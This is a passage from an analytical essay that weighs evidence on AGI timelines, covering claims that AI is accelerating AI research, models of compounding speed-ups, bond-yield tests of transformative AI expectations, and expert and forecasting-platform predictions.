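The flat years before 2026 also suggest that the later speed-up could have come from delayed human research rather than from AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The speed-up would then have come from a backlog of human ideas and spare computing power, which OpenAI can use up only once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations need to beat.

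Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, gives gw some support. It also seems to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

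Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, three METR staff members suggested that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays the same. They may well be right, but then Anthropic's acceleration, which appears in a capability index, only weakly confirms OpenAI's, which appears in a measure of text prediction.

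### How much of the work AI does

Companies also publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but they are a poorer measure of the pace of progress than they seem. Anthropic's best-known figure is that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but the trend is very short, since the share was under 1% as recently as February.

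Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day as they once had. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

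Anthropic employees gave higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

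The meaning of "12 times faster" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which AI speeds up a company's staff fourfold if the company would be equally happy keeping the AI or losing it and having every technical employee get through four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. People who answer a Slack poll by clicking an emoji probably haven't made that comparison. Redwood Research thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely when it wrote about Mythos.

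### When a speed-up compounds

Even if each generation of AI makes research faster, progress may not accelerate, because discoveries also get harder. In a simple illustrative model, progress comes in equal steps. Each step multiplies the speed of research by *a*, because the new AI helps more, and multiplies the effort needed for the next step by *d*, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Each step then takes *d*/*a* times as long as the one before.

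| Step | *a* = 1.5, *d* = 1.2 | *a* = 1.2, *d* = 1.5 | As in the first case, but 3 months of every step can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.75 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 89.4 | 4.2 |
| Total time for all further steps | Never exceeds 60 months | No limit | No limit |

In the first case, the steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. No real process could do that, so at some point *a* would have to fall or *d* would have to rise. In the second case, AI makes research 20% faster at every step, but progress still slows down. Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore not enough to show that the speed-up compounds. It compounds only if each generation of AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of discoveries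 slows it down.

Nobody has measured *a* or *d*, and the data so far don't show which is larger. METR compared growth before and after October 2025, which is the right way to look for a change of pace. If the speed-up were compounding, the curve would keep getting steeper after the change. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to distinguish such a curve from a straight line.

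### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the speed-up could compound very quickly. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra starts from the claim that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If computing power is growing no faster than before, the algorithms must be improving at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which follows if algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the growth. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the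 size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics, with labour and experiments equally important:

rate of improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour, so the range of 2 to 3 for the rate becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra puts the present speed-up at about 10, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls.

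If AI already does that much, and better AI will do more, each further gain should come sooner than the last. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz says that one puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Progress this year was faster than many forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

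However, the figure of 10 depends heavily on the starting factor, because the calculation squares small differences. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, and the same arithmetic gives a labour speed-up of about 5 to 7 before allowing for harder discoveries. If the true factor is 1.4, the result is about 3. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning explains most of the change, the calculation is almost no evidence of how much AI helps researchers. The staff polls are so loose that their agreement with the figure supports it less than it appears to.

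### Compute, harder discoveries and slow experiments

Cotra's formula also assumes an answer to the most important objection, that computing power will hold research back. It assumes that extra labour always helps, though with diminishing returns. With a fixed supply of chips, 100 times the labour improves algorithms 10 times as fast. But suppose that each useful experiment needs a certain number of chips for a certain time, and that no amount of thought can replace it. Once all the chips were busy, AI could help only by choosing better experiments, and extra labour would add nothing once every experiment was well chosen.

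Better algorithms can loosen this limit by reducing the computing power needed to repeat old experiments. They help less with new experiments if small models don't show what will work at full size, since researchers then have to test their ideas on ever larger models. Only the companies can determine how often that happens. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

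METR's finding about training compute slightly weakens Erdil's objection that past progress doesn't show what research effort can achieve alone. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though the growth of its training compute did not. But compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show whether progress could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips, as a software-only singularity requires.

In the simple model, *d* represents diminishing returns, and gw's account of OpenAI shows how a company can misjudge them. If a laboratory works through a two-year backlog in six months, its discoveries will seem to be getting easier, but they may get much harder when the backlog runs out.

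Slow experiments have a different effect from diminishing returns. Brinsa observes that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still have to wait for a training run. In the last column of the table, three months of each step are waiting time, so progress can never exceed four times its starting speed. That would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but at four times today's pace, a decade of progress would still take only two and a half years. The objection is therefore much stronger against Cotra's one-year extrapolation than against the idea that AI will transform AI research.

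METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

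### From AI research to every other field

Even a compounding speed-up would produce AGI only if it extended to work outside AI research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to wider abilities. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. A company could keep doubling its pace on both measures without its models getting much better at running a building site or advising a family through a divorce.

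Patel's reply that better learning methods help everywhere is most convincing for methods that let a model learn from fewer examples. If automated researchers found a way for models to master a trade from a hundred cases instead of a hundred thousand, the shortage of data in most fields would matter far less. If they mainly found better ways to use plentiful data and automatic checks, the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in ordinary professional work would grow. Astra's weaker results on professional work, and the growing gap Naam found between METR's test tasks and real ones, fit the second possibility better.

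Epoch AI or METR could help answer this by using METR's method to calculate how fast scores grew before and after October 2025, separately for tasks with automatic checks and tasks that experts have to judge. If growth on the expert-judged tasks also sped up by a factor of nearly two, in fields where no company had bought practice material, that would be good evidence that faster AI research carries over to other work. If growth sped up only on the automatically checked tasks, that would mean AI is improving faster at the kind of work it already did best.

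## What economic data and market prices show

If AI is becoming better than people at most kinds of work, data on output, wages and jobs should eventually show it. Interest rates might show it sooner, because they depend partly on what investors expect over the next 10 or 30 years.

### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using market prices to forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Their argument is about saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to put money aside now, and neither does someone who expects everyone to be dead by then. If many people thought either of these things, savings would become scarce, borrowers would have to pay more for them, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would go up. In its simplest form the rule is

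r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the annual growth people expect over it. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less people value the future than the present, whether from impatience or because they may not live to see it. The parameter θ is how much they dislike being poor now and rich later.

If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used growth of 30%, which gives 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ. If people saw a 5% chance each year that AI would kill everyone, ρ would be about 6%, and the real rate would be about 8% even with growth of 2%.

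The post supports the rule with data on inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. It says that the data points overlap and are not independent. The evidence on the risk of death is more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

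### What rates have done since 2021

Real interest rates have risen a lot since 2021. According to State Street, the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from a low of about −1.1% in mid-2021 to roughly 1.9% in April 2026. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) gives a monthly average of 2.78% for October, and EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives 2.91% for December 2.

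With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a real rate of 2.91% implies expected growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. Nobody knows the true value of θ, but the implied growth is about 1% at θ = 2 and still only 3.8% at θ = 0.5. For the same real rate to imply explosive growth of 10%, θ would have to be about 0.2, meaning that people hardly mind being poor now and rich later.

The bigger problem is that the formula leaves out many other influences on real rates. It converts the mid-2021 rate into expected growth of −2.1% a year for a decade, which hardly anybody expected. Central banks, government deficits and nervous savers can evidently move real rates by several points without any change in expected growth.

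In an interview recorded in March, Basil Halperin, one of the argument's three authors, attributed the rise in interest rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy (Mercatus Center (2026), in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). He said it would be hard to infer even 5% growth from interest rates, but he thinks they can rule out a strong expectation of 30% growth soon. In September he told Fortune that real rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, and attributed part of the rise to the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres, about 2% of GDP (Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He thought that if growth of 10% or more were coming, its effect on rates would "just swamp everything else".

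That is right for investors who are sure of such growth, but much less so for investors who think it merely possible. Suppose the economy will grow at either 2% or 30% a year for the next ten years, with ρ = 1% and θ = 1 as before.

| Chance investors give to 30% growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 31.0% |

Rates rise slowly at first because an extra dollar is worth little to people who have become enormously rich. Bond buyers therefore care mostly about the case where growth stays ordinary. If the boom didn't start until 2030, the effect on today's ten-year rate would be even smaller.

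A market rate of 2.91% is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth, because something else would have to be holding rates down by more than six percentage points. A 10% or 20% chance would add one or two points, which other influences could easily hide. So the test is evidence against the claim that investors as a group expect AGI to transform the economy within ten years, but it can't show that they dismiss the idea.

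### Do rates respond to AI at all?

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. On the simple argument, they should rise when AI progress speeds up. Yields fell mostly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

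Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or a slightly smaller chance of utopia or extinction, which would be an odd response to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the possibility that the gains go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of their income in safe bonds. They mention a related study by Björkegren, in which yields fell after releases of closed AI models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download. This fits Andrews and Farboodi's explanation if open models spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

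Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They replied that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich minority would still push interest rates up by saving less, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The second argument is weaker, because an economy can grow very fast while most of the gains go to the owners of chips and data centres. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain in theory. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

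If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI. This is a bigger problem for inferring AI timelines from bond prices than the uncertainty about θ.

Expectations of AI probably do not explain the rise in the long-run real interest rate since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in estimates of that rate over three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, while the rate rose by about one point overall. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. However, their data stop at the end of 2025, and three-day windows would miss anything that builds up gradually, such as borrowing.

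Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, which pushes up interest rates even if ordinary savers have no expectations about AGI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also finds that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but that weaker housing investment has offset the effect for now.

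Others blame higher yields on government finances. In October, about 80% of a panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) argues that if the AI boom had been driving up long-term yields, those yields should have dropped when AI shares fell in early November. Two-year and ten-year yields did drop, but the yield for the ten years starting a decade from now did not. One week is weak evidence for a conclusion about several years, and investors often buy government bonds in a sell-off because they are safe. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes this happening in October, before yields rose again on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise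 rates to slow inflation.

Investors could also be wrong. Chow and colleagues accept this, and point out that anyone who thinks so can profit by betting that real rates will rise. A bet made at the end of 2022, when the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, would have paid off by March 2026, when Halperin put the rate at 2.75%. But that profit wouldn't show that the bettors were right about AGI, because deficits and central banks explain the rise at least as well.

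### Why share prices are a poorer guide

Huang declared that AGI had arrived while US markets were closed for a long weekend. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while SoftBank's rose 2% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. After his earlier declaration, in March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. If he is right, traders were responding much more to news about which company was ahead than to the claim about AGI.

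Halperin calls stocks "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". Fierce competition could leave AI companies with thin profits however good their models are, and a risk of extinction would push share prices down. Even good news can lower share prices if it raises real interest rates, because a share is a claim on future profits and a higher rate makes those profits worth less today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $74 now at a real rate of 3% but only $35 at 11%, so expected profits would have to more than double to keep the share price the same.

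### Taking the economic definition at its word

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. The most direct evidence of this would be employers choosing AI over competent people for jobs that together account for more than half of all wages. The employers would need to be free to choose either, and to compare the full cost of each, including supervision and mistakes. Pay for those jobs would then fall towards the cost of running the AI, unless people had moved on to other work. Workers would also receive a smaller share of national income.

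*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how large these effects could be by 2030 in three scenarios. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would be very hard to detect in official figures. In the most extreme, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even in that scenario, AI does slightly less than half of today's cognitive work, so if AI did most valuable work, the economic changes would be obvious without statistical analysis.

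The US jobs report of November 6 doesn't suggest mass replacement of workers by AI. It showed 165,000 new jobs, according to Brooks, when forecasters had expected 70,000. But a national total is a crude measure, because software companies could be hiring far fewer junior programmers while hospitals hire more nurses.

The evidence on productivity is mixed. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Barr, who modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real interest rate because productivity had improved. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation by making production cheaper. But the Minneapolis Fed had found no clear sign of this by August, and noted that gains from new technologies usually take time.

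Revenue points the other way. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion in late August, up 106% on a year earlier, and Halperin said in March that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. These figures measure different things. Nvidia's revenue is mostly what other companies spend on AI in the hope of making a profit. Anthropic's is closer to what customers think AI is worth, though it could be lower or higher than the value of the work AI does. An AI that did $100 worth of work for $5 would add only $5 to its maker's revenue, while a company that bought AI for its staff and found no use for it would still add the full price.

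The spending also makes the growth figures harder to interpret, because a new data centre adds to investment in GDP whether or not anyone ends up needing it. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the macroeconomists surveyed on November 30 expect growth to continue, and think a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next recession. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026. Executives evidently expect large returns, even if bond buyers don't expect explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which this spending implies high growth expectations, with wide uncertainty.

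### Limited ability or slow adoption

National accounts can look much the same whether AI can do only a few tasks or can do many but is not yet widely used. Suppose AI halves the cost of every task it is used for. In one economy, it is good enough for tasks that make up 3% of all costs, and every company uses it for them. In another, it is good enough for tasks that make up 30% of costs, but companies so far use it for only a tenth of those. Both economies save 1.5% of their costs, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if spread over five years. In the second economy, though, most of AI's effect is still to come.

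Weak economic totals could therefore mean that bottlenecks outside the laboratory are delaying the effects of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or that today's models are just not very good at most jobs. Some individual cases are also hard to classify. Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". That would count as a success on a benchmark but as no time saved in a productivity survey.

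Data on companies that adopted AI early and reorganized around it would be more informative than national averages. If these companies produce much more with the same staff than similar companies that haven't done so, slow adoption is holding back national output. If they don't, the limit is more likely to be the AI. Researchers would have to account for well-run companies tending to adopt new technology first. Ideally, they would compare offices of the same company that got the tools at different times for reasons unrelated to performance.

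Long-term interest rates are also a partial check. If slow adoption were delaying explosive growth only briefly, investors who understood this would demand much higher rates on 30-year bonds, and they do not. A gradual rise to 4% or 5% growth over several decades, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would be much harder to detect in bond prices.

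## How far forecasts of AGI can be trusted

Bond prices show only indirectly what investors expect from AI. Surveys and forecasting sites ask people directly when AGI will arrive, but the answers depend heavily on who responds and how the question defines AGI.

### What a panel of experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments have been very accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate for years, though that research was on geopolitics.

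The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

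The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057, and the chance by 2039 falls to 20%.

The panel has been too cautious about the near future. In the same round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after that survey closed.

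These errors are a reason to think 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much. Someone can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right that an AI with high scores is far from able to do every office job.

### Earlier surveys of researchers

A much larger survey, from October 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. The survey defined two milestones rather than using the term "AGI". "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

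The two dates were 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. Two earlier surveys had found a similar gap. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

| Survey | Even odds that AI can do every task | Even odds that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

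Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that, before answering, people who got the question about occupations had to think about surgeons and truck drivers and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Answers also depended heavily on whether respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years and the second group's a wait of 17.

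Comparing surveys from different years is even harder. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and got a median date of 2040, earlier than the 2023 survey's. But only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and AGI researchers were the most likely to reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used an easier milestone, machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

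Grace's team tried to limit self-selection by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. But in *FAQ*, Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey did not ask for a date, and a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting somebody to build AGI by 2030 with a new method. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% were from companies, and it quotes the result without a definition of AGI. The "current approaches" were those of early 2025 or before, and developers have changed their methods since.

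### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which scores them once the outcome is known. It has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which doesn't require a robot, and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists the requirements for the harder question. A single system must:

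- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, using a robot body;
- average 90% on a large set of expert questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Frontier models can probably meet the last two requirements already, so the forecast is mostly about robotics and a strict Turing test. An AI that did every office job superbly would not count as AGI if it couldn't build the car.

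The figures below for 2020 to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the page.

| When people forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | |
| 2022 | | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
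| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Nearly all of the change in the median forecast for general AI came between 2022 and 2023, when it moved about 26 years earlier. It then moved later for a while before moving earlier again, and it is now only about a year earlier than in 2023. A forecast that can move this much in one year is not precise to within a year or two.

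Metaculus's forecasts also don't fit together well. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the dates as a single timeline that forecasters agree on.

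### Predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so by 1985, or for decades afterwards. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. He later moved the date to the end of 2026, according to *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name.

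The Metaculus median date for weakly general AI, January 2026, also passed without the event. This is a milder failure, since a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later.

Sceptics have been just as wrong about particular abilities. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that beating the top human players might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Solving such a problem was one of only six tasks, out of 39, that they gave AI a less than even chance of managing within ten years, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three.

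Optimists have mostly been wrong about general ability, while sceptics have mostly been wrong about single tasks. One would expect both errors if individual tasks are easier to automate than they look, but a machine that can do all of them is harder to build than past successes suggest. The sceptics' mistakes are therefore good evidence that AI will quickly master the next hard benchmark, but much weaker evidence that AGI is close.

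Famous failures are also a poor sample of forecasts, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. A complete record is more informative. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the following year and later grades them, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. That is a respectable record for forecasts one year ahead, but a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

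### How *AI 2027* has done

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 is specific enough to be unusually easy to check. It describes AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. The scenario can therefore be wrong in many details and still be roughly right about the pace.

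Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 themselves. The table shows some of their results, and two predictions for the end of 2026 for which there is now other evidence.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
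| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October |
| The leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of two months at most |
| AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, on the forecasters' reading of METR's report |
| By the end of 2026, AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability (from the model behind the scenario) | Astra manages about one week, at 50% reliability |

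Their overall figure, that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, depends on how they combined the results. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. They preferred to average by category, which made their forecasts look worse, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously.

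An outside tally from April 2026 is harder to interpret. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind, but it puts another 13 in a vague category called "emerging".

The scenario has been more accurate than most people would have expected of such a detailed story. However, its boldest claims are about 2027, and its roughly correct predictions about revenue and coding in 2025 only weakly support them.

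### Do good short-term forecasters agree about AGI?

In a public exercise to forecast AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* If the first group had done better, its longer forecasts would deserve more weight.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. The AI companies earned about twice as much as the forecasters had predicted.

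Epoch AI gives one reason why such results can't settle the argument about AGI. Lifland and Erdil disagree by many years about when it will arrive, mainly because they disagree about how much we can learn from benchmarks. They could both predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree as much as before about when AGI will arrive.

### Is expert opinion converging?

Many forecasts have moved earlier, even Chollet's, but there is little evidence that answers to the same question are getting closer together.

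On Metaculus, the range covering the middle half of the forecast for when general AI will arrive shrank from about 17 years in October 2025 to less than nine in the second half of 2026. This doesn't necessarily show growing agreement, because any range tends to shrink as the expected date gets nearer. In both cases the late end of the range was six to seven times as far away as the early end, so forecasters were about as uncertain as before in relative terms.

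Different groups' forecasts also remain far apart. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who attended a summit on existential risk, and half of the 59 who shared their answers in February 2026 gave a median date between about 2032 and 2037. Two months later, the institute's experts gave a date of 2050, though for a demanding definition. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is distant are less likely to choose a career in AI safety or attend such a summit.

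Employees of AI companies are a selected group too, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to join. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that company leaders' forecasts still deserve some weight, because these leaders see new systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although they have been too optimistic. Forecasts are also filtered as they spread. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* observes that people are more likely to repeat a shockingly early date than a guess of some time after 2100.

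Careless comparisons can make opinion seem to converge when it hasn't. *Situational Awareness* claims that expert medians fell "from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033" in six years. The first date matches the surveys of AI researchers and the second is the Metaculus median from February 2026, so the two dates come from different people answering different questions. The post also gives the median of the 2023 researcher survey as 2040, but it was 2047.

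If the groups came to agree, their agreement would be some evidence, because people should change their minds when they see AI solve famous problems. But if they had all relied on the same METR report, as November's forecasters did, it would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

Shifts in forecasts caused by fashion are hard to distinguish from reasonable responses to news, but fashion should produce swings that later reverse. There are some signs of this. The Metaculus medians drifted to later dates after the large jump of 2023, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Neither reversal was large, though, and new evidence could explain both.

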